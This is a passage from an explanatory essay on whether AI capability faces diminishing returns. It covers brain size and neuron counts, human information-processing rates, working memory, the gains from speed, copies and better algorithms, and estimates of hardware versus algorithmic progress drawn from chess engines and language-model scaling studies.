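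The fossil dates fit his claim. *Australopithecus* appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* a little under two million years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago, so the second step took slightly less time than the first. Their typical brain volumes were very roughly 450, 900 and 1,350 cubic centimetres. Each step therefore added about 450 cubic centimetres, which was a 100% increase the first time and a 50% increase the second, so even here the choice of unit affects whether returns seem to diminish.

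However, elapsed time is a poor measure of how strong selection was. If competition between early humans made intelligence more valuable, stronger selection could have kept intelligence rising at the same pace even as each improvement became harder to find. Looking at our own ancestors also introduces a bias, because a lineage that stalled at the level of *Australopithecus* would not have produced anyone able to study it.

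Yudkowsky also holds that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, meaning a better-organised brain, rather than from brain size. A human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which seems a small increase to explain why humans build space rockets while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks.

### Neuron counts

Volume is a crude measure because neurons are packed more densely in some brains than in others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. The figures in the table are approximate. The chimpanzee's are estimated from its brain size, and the pilot whale's comes from a different team that used a different method.

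| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | 37 billion |

A large increase in neurons often seems to bring a modest gain in intelligence. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of the extra ones are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. A pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons as a person in the cortex, the part most involved in reasoning, but there is no sign that it reasons twice as well. Ravens have about a fifth as many neurons in the part of the brain that corresponds to the cortex as chimpanzees have in theirs, but did about as well as great apes in some tests of planning.

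Macaques, chimpanzees and humans are harder to fit on a single curve. A chimpanzee has about three and a half times as many cortical neurons as a macaque, and a person has less than three times as many as a chimpanzee. Yet the difference in practical power is much larger between humans and chimpanzees than between chimpanzees and macaques. Diminishing returns to neurons alone can't explain this, so something besides the number of neurons must have changed. It could have been the algorithms, as Yudkowsky thinks.

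Brain size is also limited by constraints that don't apply to machines. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about six kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. A person with twice as many neurons would need roughly 500 extra kilocalories a day, which is a heavy burden for an animal that often goes hungry. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, although some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply, not her pelvis, limits growth before birth. Wiring takes up space too. Doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of possible connections, so a larger brain must leave out a larger share of them.

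Natural selection stops enlarging a brain once extra tissue would mean fewer offspring. Human brains have not grown much in the last 300,000 years, and the main reason may be that larger brains need more food, rather than that further thinking would have been of little use. A data centre can use a million times the 20 watts that a human brain uses, if the results are worth the electricity bill. Machines have their own limits, but the size of the human brain isn't a good guide to them.

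### Culture or individual intelligence

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that people dominate other animals mainly because they accumulate knowledge over generations, and less because each of them is clever. One of his examples is Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate the same nardoo plant as the local Yandruwandha people but didn't prepare it in the way that removes its harmful effects, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had human brains but lacked knowledge that no individual could have worked out in time.

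Experiments give some support to this view. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. But children of that age are far from fully developed, and adult humans are much better than adult chimpanzees at physical reasoning too.

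A small improvement in social learning can have a large effect. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. The total then settles at

knowledge = 1/(1 − r)

If people pass on 90 per cent of their knowledge, the total is 10 units. If they pass on 99 per cent, it is 100 units, so improving the accuracy of learning by a tenth produces ten times the knowledge. These are increasing returns to ability, but they go to a population over many generations, not to any one person.

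Yudkowsky notes that agriculture, science and computers all arrived without any change in the design of human brains. He infers that an AI should grow faster than civilisation did, since it could use its gains to improve its own brain. But the same history shows that practical power can grow enormously while individual ability stays roughly constant. Someone who credits the whole difference between a modern human and a chimpanzee to intelligence is including the effects of thousands of years of other people's discoveries.

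Individual ability still matters, because chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned much human culture. But the argument about culture weakens the analogy that an AI would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. An AI trained on human writing starts with most of our recorded knowledge, and so do the people it would compete with. To gain the kind of advantage humans have over chimpanzees, it would have to add to that knowledge much faster than people do, or share it much better.

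### Extrapolating from a narrow range

The human studies cover a small range of intelligence, and the scale they use, IQ, doesn't extend far beyond it because it ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, about one person in 740 scores above 145. A score above 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, which is many times more people than are alive, so no one could check it against a real population. An AI can take an IQ test, but once it answers every question correctly, the test can't measure how much further its ability goes.

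A straight line within the human range is also compatible with a ceiling outside it. Suppose the benefit of being x standard deviations above average is

benefit = 1 − e^(−x/20)

which can never exceed 1. Near the average, this curve is almost the same as the straight line x/20.

| Standard deviations above average | Straight line | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.139 |
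| 20 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

No study of people could easily tell the two apart. Hardly anyone is more than three standard deviations above average, and luck and personality affect most outcomes much more than the small difference in that row. The same problem applies to the Swedish plateau, since a limit on how much employers pay the cleverest men doesn't imply a limit on what a far more capable mind could discover. Evidence from beyond the human range must come from machines, and their ability also depends on speed, memory and the number of copies, which hardly vary among people.

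## What do speed, memory, copies and better algorithms each add?

Chollet's claim that humans are near the optimum concerns how well a mind learns from experience. The main reply is that a machine could leave people far behind even if it learned no better than they do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that a vastly superhuman mind could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance vastly outstrips any current system's across many very general fields, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's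 chapter, compares intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by baking faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Faster hardware leads most directly to speed superintelligence, copies to collective superintelligence, and better algorithms to quality superintelligence. Memory has no corresponding form, though Bostrom counts it among the advantages of digital hardware.

### Speed

Bostrom estimates that digital components are about ten million times as fast as neurons. His simplest example is an emulation, a software copy of a human brain. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his claim that an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

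Speed matters most for serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Yudkowsky points out that somebody had to discover electricity before anyone could invent the transistor, and that extra researchers couldn't have done both at once. The brain is badly suited to long chains of steps. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, a limit neuroscientists call the hundred-step rule. The brain compensates by doing billions of things in parallel.

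Computers can follow far longer chains of steps than people can. Yudkowsky calculates that a conversation lasting 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10^12 remarks in a row. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. But one of those steps may be a single multiplication, while a remark takes the speaker's brain several seconds. A machine's thinking speed also depends on how many steps its program needs for each thought. Today's chatbots write tens of words a second and people speak two or three, so a chatbot produces words perhaps twenty times as fast as a person.

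Zheng and Meister (2024) surveyed decades of measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and estimated that people think at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A very fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

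Finger speed doesn't seem to limit how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. One champion needed about 5.5 seconds to study the cube. It could have been in any of roughly 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
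| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

Ten bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the rates for reading and speaking are several times higher. All these rates are tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the difference to people's inability to follow more than one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a powerful advantage under a time limit.

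The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, which would make the rate vastly higher. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses. The estimate also doesn't measure how good a decision is. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, choosing one conveys at most five bits, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion. Zheng and Meister nevertheless write that machines will excel at every human task simply because their computing power keeps doubling. Their data don't support this, because a high rate of decisions is little use without a good way of making them.

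The estimate is more useful for judging how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would collect less than 4 gigabytes. Developers train large language models on something like ten trillion words. At the typist's rate of five bits a word, that is about 1,600 times as much. A machine can therefore learn much less from each sentence than a person does and still end up knowing more.

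Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. If an agent and its whole environment speed up together, their interaction stays the same. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, but it also receives less information per unit of its own time. An AI running a million times faster than a person would wait the equivalent of 116 days for someone to take ten seconds to answer a question. That time is useful only if the AI can still work something out from what it already knows, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. Mathematicians would reach this limit late because they need few new observations, while experimental scientists would soon be waiting for results.

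As a teenager, Yudkowsky expected faster computers to drive an intelligence explosion. By 2013, he thought that better algorithms would matter more, and that an AI would spread onto existing machines rather than wait for faster chips. Searching a list shows how a better algorithm can beat raw speed. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that reads from the top needs about 500,000 steps on average. A program that opens the list in the middle, discards the wrong half and repeats needs about 20. Even on a computer 10,000 times faster, the first program would take about 2.5 times as long as the second takes on the slow one. With a billion names, it would take about 1,700 times as long. However, not every problem has such a shortcut.

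### Memory

A person can hold only a few items in working memory and relate them to one another at once. In the 1950s the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven. Nelson Cowan later revised it to about four "chunks", groups that a person treats as single items, and his *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognizes an emergency number, James Bond and two other familiar patterns.

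The number of items people can recall varies with the material, from about eight digits or six words to only one or two shaded cubes. When experimenters stop people from silently rehearsing a list, they recall about three chunks however long the list is, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. Psychologists also dispute what the limit consists of. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes one school that thinks memory has about four separate slots, and another that thinks items share a resource, so that each extra item makes the others less precise.

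Working memory's limit seems to affect the links between items more than the items themselves. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports an experiment in which people memorized lists of words and were then tested on a word picked at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but nearly all their mistakes were other words from the same list. This means they still knew the words and had lost track of which belonged where.

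In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once. Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. For instance, fertiliser might help more on wet soil than on dry, and that difference might be larger for wheat than for barley. The contrast between the crops might in turn be larger in spring than in autumn. Participants had to consider all the variables together, so splitting the problem into easier parts didn't help much. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The 30 participants were all academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so inexperience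 with graphs probably doesn't explain the results.

Chollet acknowledges that machines can have unlimited working memory, but Noahpinion quotes him as saying that such advantages are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Someone who can't remember 500 measurements can write them down, and someone who can't multiply quickly can use a calculator.

Towell calls this the weakest part of Chollet's argument, because a notebook can store 500 variables but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time, and would miss a pattern that appears only when all of them are considered together. A simple calculation supports his point. Five hundred variables form about 2.6 billion groups of four. A person who inspected one group every second without stopping would need about 82 years, and could still miss a pattern that involved five variables.

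But a person with a notebook may be able to handle a pattern that involves 500 variables. Imagine a lamp connected to 500 switches that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who could see only 499 of the switches would have to guess whether the lamp was on, if the last one was equally likely to be up or down. Yet a child who knew the rule could work it out by going along the row and keeping a tally. Discovering the rule would be much harder, and such rules are also very hard for neural networks to learn. People can handle a problem with many variables if they can break the work into small steps and there aren't too many steps.

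Towell's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. Where each amino acid ends up depends on many of the others, and scientists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that some of the best results still came from Foldit, a project that used guesses from large numbers of volunteers. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

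Towell says that AlphaFold holds the whole network of interactions in view at once, which no person could do with a notebook. That is true overall, but much of the program's calculation deals with two or three amino acids at a time. It keeps an estimate for each pair, uses groups of three to make the estimates consistent, and repeats the process many times. A chain of 300 amino acids has about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million groups of three. A person could do any small part of this on paper but could not finish it all. AlphaFold's advantage over a person with a notebook therefore comes at least as much from speed as from a wider view.

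AlphaFold also gives Chollet some support. People designed it and trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. Because it needed so many solved examples, AlphaFold is not evidence of superhuman intelligence in the narrow sense. Biologists also use it as a tool, much as Chollet suggested.

AlphaFold counts for or against his claim depending on what he means by a tool. If he means notebooks and calculators, protein folding is a counterexample, since biologists had those for decades without solving the problem. If a tool can be any computer program, including one more able than its user, the claim is true but uninformative, because it means only that people can match an AI by using an AI. With AlphaFold, scientists still choose which protein to study and what to do with the answer. If a future system made those choices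 as well, its owner would get its results without having its ability.

### Copies

Training a human expert takes decades, and the expertise is lost when the expert retires. Once an AI has been trained, its developer can run as many copies as its computers can hold. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*. However, Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than existing human groups.

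One use of copies is to let many of them attempt the same problem. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
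| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |

Copies are very useful when a single attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If that chance is 1 per cent, the first hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63 per cent. The next hundred add only 23 percentage points, so returns diminish. If the chance per attempt is 0.001 per cent, all hundred will still almost always fail.

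The formula is too optimistic if copies of the same system fail in the same ways. Suppose each attempt by an AI has a 2 per cent chance of success on half of the problems it meets and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 1 per cent, but a hundred attempts at each problem will solve only about 43 per cent of them, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. This is easy when the answer is a proof that a computer can check or a safe combination that can be tried. Without any check, picking one of a hundred answers at random is no better than making a single attempt. Even a fairly good check may be inadequate when right answers are rare, which is what the Harvard doctors overlooked in judging their medical test. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If 1 per cent of attempts are right,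 about one in six of the answers that pass will be right. If only 0.001 per cent are right, a hundred thousand attempts will produce about one right answer, and about 5,000 wrong ones will pass with it.

A group can vote instead, but that works only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. That falls to about 2 per cent if each person is right 40 per cent of the time.

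Garry Kasparov's 1999 internet game against a "World Team" shows how much ability a group can lose when its members pool their thinking. Yudkowsky reports that more than 50,000 people took part at least once and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with strong young players coordinating them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the voters had ten thousand times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as Kasparov. He blames the team's defeat on how little information people can pass to each other. Nobody on the team could analyse a position, copy that state of mind into a hundred other heads, have each explore a variation, and then merge the results. AI systems might be able to do something similar, and they could certainly give every system in a team the skill of the best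 one.

The game is weaker evidence than it first seems. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum while they played, so he knew their plans. Many of the voters were also too weak to contribute much. More generally, Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is, although he accepts that a larger society may invent things faster.

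Copies can also divide a job between them, as far as it consists of parallel work. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, and the rest divides perfectly. Then n workers need

0.1 + 0.9/n

of the time that one worker would need. Ten workers need 19 per cent of the time and a hundred need about 11 per cent, but even a million need slightly more than 10 per cent. A single worker who was ten times as fast would need exactly 10 per cent. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. *Superintelligence 5* draws a similar conclusion, that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective one can at least as well. It considers one exception, that a group contains people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

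Science may be a large example of this. Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade does much more for science than extra scientists do, because the number of scientists has grown vastly since 1970 without progress becoming much faster, though he admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. A million AI scientists would face the same difficulty if progress hasn't sped up because problems keep getting harder, or because each discovery has to wait for the one before. They might avoid it if the cause is bureaucracy or older scientists' reluctance to change their minds.

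Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about the same question. One counted significant advances in four published lists, found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. But such lists have room for only so many entries, so the number per scientist was bound to fall as science grew. Another reader, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said that the field's early experiments were simple but that each one he did was substantially harder than the last. As a third reader complained, every explanation fits the broad facts, so we can't tell from this history how well AI copies would do.

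### Better algorithms

When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is very small, a better method can do more than extra copies because it increases p itself. Increasing p from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent raises the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds from 0.1 to 63 per cent. Matching that with copies alone would take a thousand times as many. If p is zero, copies are useless. Yudkowsky gives an example in which an imaginary opponent says that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

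Yudkowsky accepts that, in principle, an ordinary mind with enough time and paper could do anything a better mind can, since a person can carry out any computer program by hand. An immortal person who couldn't understand linear algebra could use an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann, who did understand it. But that person would still not understand it, and Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could run the same simulation. The difference between a quality superintelligence and a slow mind with unlimited time may be unimportant in theory, but it is decisive for anyone who needs an answer this century.

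Better algorithms and more hardware also make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to an innovation that costs $1 million and makes everything a company does 1 per cent better. A company worth $10 million would probably lose money on it, while one worth $1 billion would do very well. An improved algorithm likewise adds more when it runs on more hardware. This complicates Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would be mostly about algorithms. Smith describes a data-centre boom in which AI companies are spending enormous sums on hardware too.

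Better algorithms also blur the division between speed, copies and quality, because their owners can choose which to increase. If a new method gives the same answers with a tenth of the computation, the same hardware can produce each answer ten times sooner, run ten copies, or examine ten times as many possibilities before answering. The last option may produce better answers, as extra reasoning did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. How much developers gain from such methods each year is hard to measure.

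Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always behave identically is more intelligent. If speed isn't intelligence, many software improvements don't increase intelligence either. He also notes that many AI programs give better results the longer they run, though in realistic learning problems the results tend to level off below the best possible. Faster hardware therefore improves such a program's answers up to some point, after which only a better algorithm can improve them further.

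Bostrom expects that each of the three forms could eventually build the others. A speed superintelligence could design better algorithms, for example, and a quality superintelligence could organise its copies well. He distinguishes what a form can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building another form, and he thinks all three have the same indirect reach. This assumes that each is capable enough to build the others, and a large group of mediocre minds might not be.

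### Smith's gains without greater intelligence

Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about individual minds, but thinks AI could still bring huge gains in productivity. He gives three reasons, none of which requires a machine to be much more intelligent than a person.

Replication is the best supported of these advantages. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, while companies can build more data centres whenever they reinvest some of their output. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. He expects something like another industrial revolution, but not infinite growth. Companies already run many copies of AI systems, but it is uncertain how much the copies will be able to do. Many jobs are physical and would also need robots, and even a large number of copies may fail on problems with a very small p.

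Smith's next source of gain is know-how spread across an organisation. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines, and they are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Smith says nobody knows how Zeiss does it, even inside the company, because each employee has a different set of small tricks and may be unaware of some of them. He infers this from China's failure to steal the method or acquire it by hiring Zeiss's employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, have built up similar know-how over four decades.

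Smith suggests that an American refinery could record everything its workers do, using smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and have an AI combine the records and propose many small improvements. He names no company that has done this. The recordings might miss important things, such as how a material feels or what a worker decided not to do. Each proposed change would also need a trial in the plant, which takes time however fast the AI is. Smith says the method depends only on handling large amounts of data quickly, but deciding which of a thousand differences between two workers is worth testing seems to require intelligence too.

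Smith's most ambitious idea is that the world contains "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress. Language models now produce humanlike text, although nobody can fully state what they have learned. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and air turbulence might also follow cloud laws. If they do, he argues, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computing tools can match AI at science, because people have to simplify a pattern before they can explain it to one another.

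AlphaFold is probably the best scientific example of such a law, though Smith doesn't mention it. It predicts protein shapes that biologists can't work out by hand, and nobody has reduced its method to a few textbook principles. But it had 170,000 solved structures to learn from, and language models had trillions of words. Economists have only a few decades of comparable statistics for most countries, and they can't rerun a recession. With so few cases, an AI could find many complicated patterns that fit the past by accident. People can't check whether a pattern makes sense if nobody can state it, so the only test left is to wait for the next recession and see whether the pattern predicted it.

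## How are hardware and software progress measured apart?

If hardware or software ran into diminishing returns, the effect on AI would depend on how much of its progress had been coming from that source. Developers usually improve both at once, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened if only one had changed.

### Holding performance fixed

The standard method is to choose a level of performance and compare how much computing power different algorithms need to reach it. A new algorithm that needs a quarter as much as an old one quadruples effective compute on the same hardware.

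*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of computing power, GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Other GPT models show how fast scores on this test rise with training compute, so one can estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new score. The estimate implies that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

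Because computing power and efficiency multiply, their contributions add up only in logarithms:

hardware's share = log(growth in compute) / [log(growth in compute) + log(growth in efficiency)]

Suppose that each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold, and hardware supplies 59 per cent of the growth. If algorithms become six times as efficient instead, hardware supplies 47 per cent. A twofold error in the rate of algorithmic progress can therefore change whether hardware or algorithms appear to have contributed more. Compute growth is easier to measure, but estimates of it also differ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models, which would reduce hardware's share in the first example from 59 to 56 per cent.

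The choice of performance level can also change the result. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took 44 times less training compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a lower target would have made algorithms look less important, because early methods could have reached it with a modest increase in compute. With a very high target, algorithms would appear to account for nearly all the progress, since the early methods might never have reached it on any realistic machine.

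### Old and new chess programs

Chess is the easiest historical case for separating hardware progress from software progress because old programs still run and Elo ratings put all of them on one scale. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for two experiments. The first would measure how little computing power a new program needs to match an old program running on an old machine. The second would measure how much computing power an old program needs to match a new program running on a new machine.

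Christiano expected the measured gain from software to depend on whether the programs were compared on old or new computers. A new program might need only 1 per cent of the old machine's computing power to match the old program, a hundredfold gain, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's power to match the new one. Programmers write for the computers of their day, so part of a new program's advantage appears only on a big computer. He therefore wanted to separate better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

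The researcher Hippke had already tried the first experiment. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke slowed down the modern program Stockfish 8 to imitate older computers, and estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the experiment using the measured speeds of real processors, and moved the date to 1997. The programs people actually had on their home computers reached that level only around 2006. By this measure, better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

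The rerun also shows that returns to computing power, measured in rating points, diminish steeply. Hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish could examine per move, starting from about 17 million. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the twelfth by 335. The first six halvings together lowered it by 272 points, and the next six by 1,127. An extra doubling therefore adds far fewer points on a modern machine than it did on a slow one.

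For the second experiment, Hippke first set Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, and a program that always loses can't receive a meaningful rating. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, while good home computers became about eight times as fast over the same period. Hardware therefore supplied three doublings of effective compute and software supplied five, so software accounted for five eighths of the growth.

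Hardware's share of the improvement is less certain when measured in rating points. The 2013 version of Stockfish gained 189 points when run eight times as fast. That is 50 per cent of the 379-point gap between the versions on a list that compares many programs. It is 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions, but those tests exaggerate differences. Hippke ran only very fast games and assumed that slower ones would give similar results.

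Results are similarly mixed for programs that solve mathematical problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and describes a comparison of optimisation programs from about 2001 and 2020. Computers became about 20 times as fast over that period. Better algorithms brought a ninefold speedup on linear problems and a fiftyfold speedup on harder ones in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Hardware's share was thus 58 per cent for the linear problems and 43 per cent for the harder ones. These averages leave out the problems that the old programs couldn't solve at all, where better algorithms may matter most.

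### Estimates for language models

Nobody can retrain the language models of 2014 on today's computers at full scale, so most estimates rely on statistics. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula in which a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. They then let algorithms improve steadily with time t, as if each year multiplied the size N of every model and the amount of data D that it had learned from:

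effective size = N × e^(at)
effective data = D × e^(bt)

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7 times a year (with a range of 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three. Over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times from algorithms and about a million times from computing power. Measured in logarithms, hardware therefore supplied 58 per cent of the growth. The researchers warn that no pair of models in their data shows an algorithmic gain anywhere near 22,000 times.

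The calculation assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Ho later called this assumption clearly false and conceded that it might have biased the estimate substantially. When Epoch AI updated the data, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

A single test rarely covers many years of progress, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

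score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent and α depends on the test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Since many models have taken several tests, the scores link old models and easy tests to new models and hard tests.

To separate algorithms from compute, they needed to know how much capability rises with compute alone. They wrote

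C = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Meta had trained three families of Llama models, each with four sizes and the same methods throughout, and the differences within each family gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Small differences in k change the estimated gain a lot, because k appears inside an exponential. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 implies a fourfold gain each year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies a twentyfold gain. Including statistical error, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, hardware's share of progress could then be anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent. Most of this uncertainty comes from twelve models made by one company, and the researchers don't know why Llama 3.1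 differs from the others.

Other researchers measure how quickly models trained with less compute match the scores of earlier models trained with more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each of several scores. That amount fell 16-fold a year in the median result and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

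The separate results behind these averages vary enormously. At one score the requirement seemed to fall by half in a year, and at another by a factor of 30,000. The first result came from two models released five weeks apart and got no weight in the average, but the second came from six models released within seven months and was counted. A reader of the full post blamed a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. The author left those models out and still got averages of 16 and 44. The reader then withdrew the objection but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter.

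Catching up is also easier than leading, because once a model has reached some level of performance, other developers know it is possible and can train smaller models on its answers. A rapid fall in the cost of last year's performance therefore doesn't mean that the best possible performance is rising equally fast. Progress at the frontier is more relevant for forecasting how far AI will exceed people, but it is harder to measure because that requires estimating how well the old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

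### When the gain depends on scale

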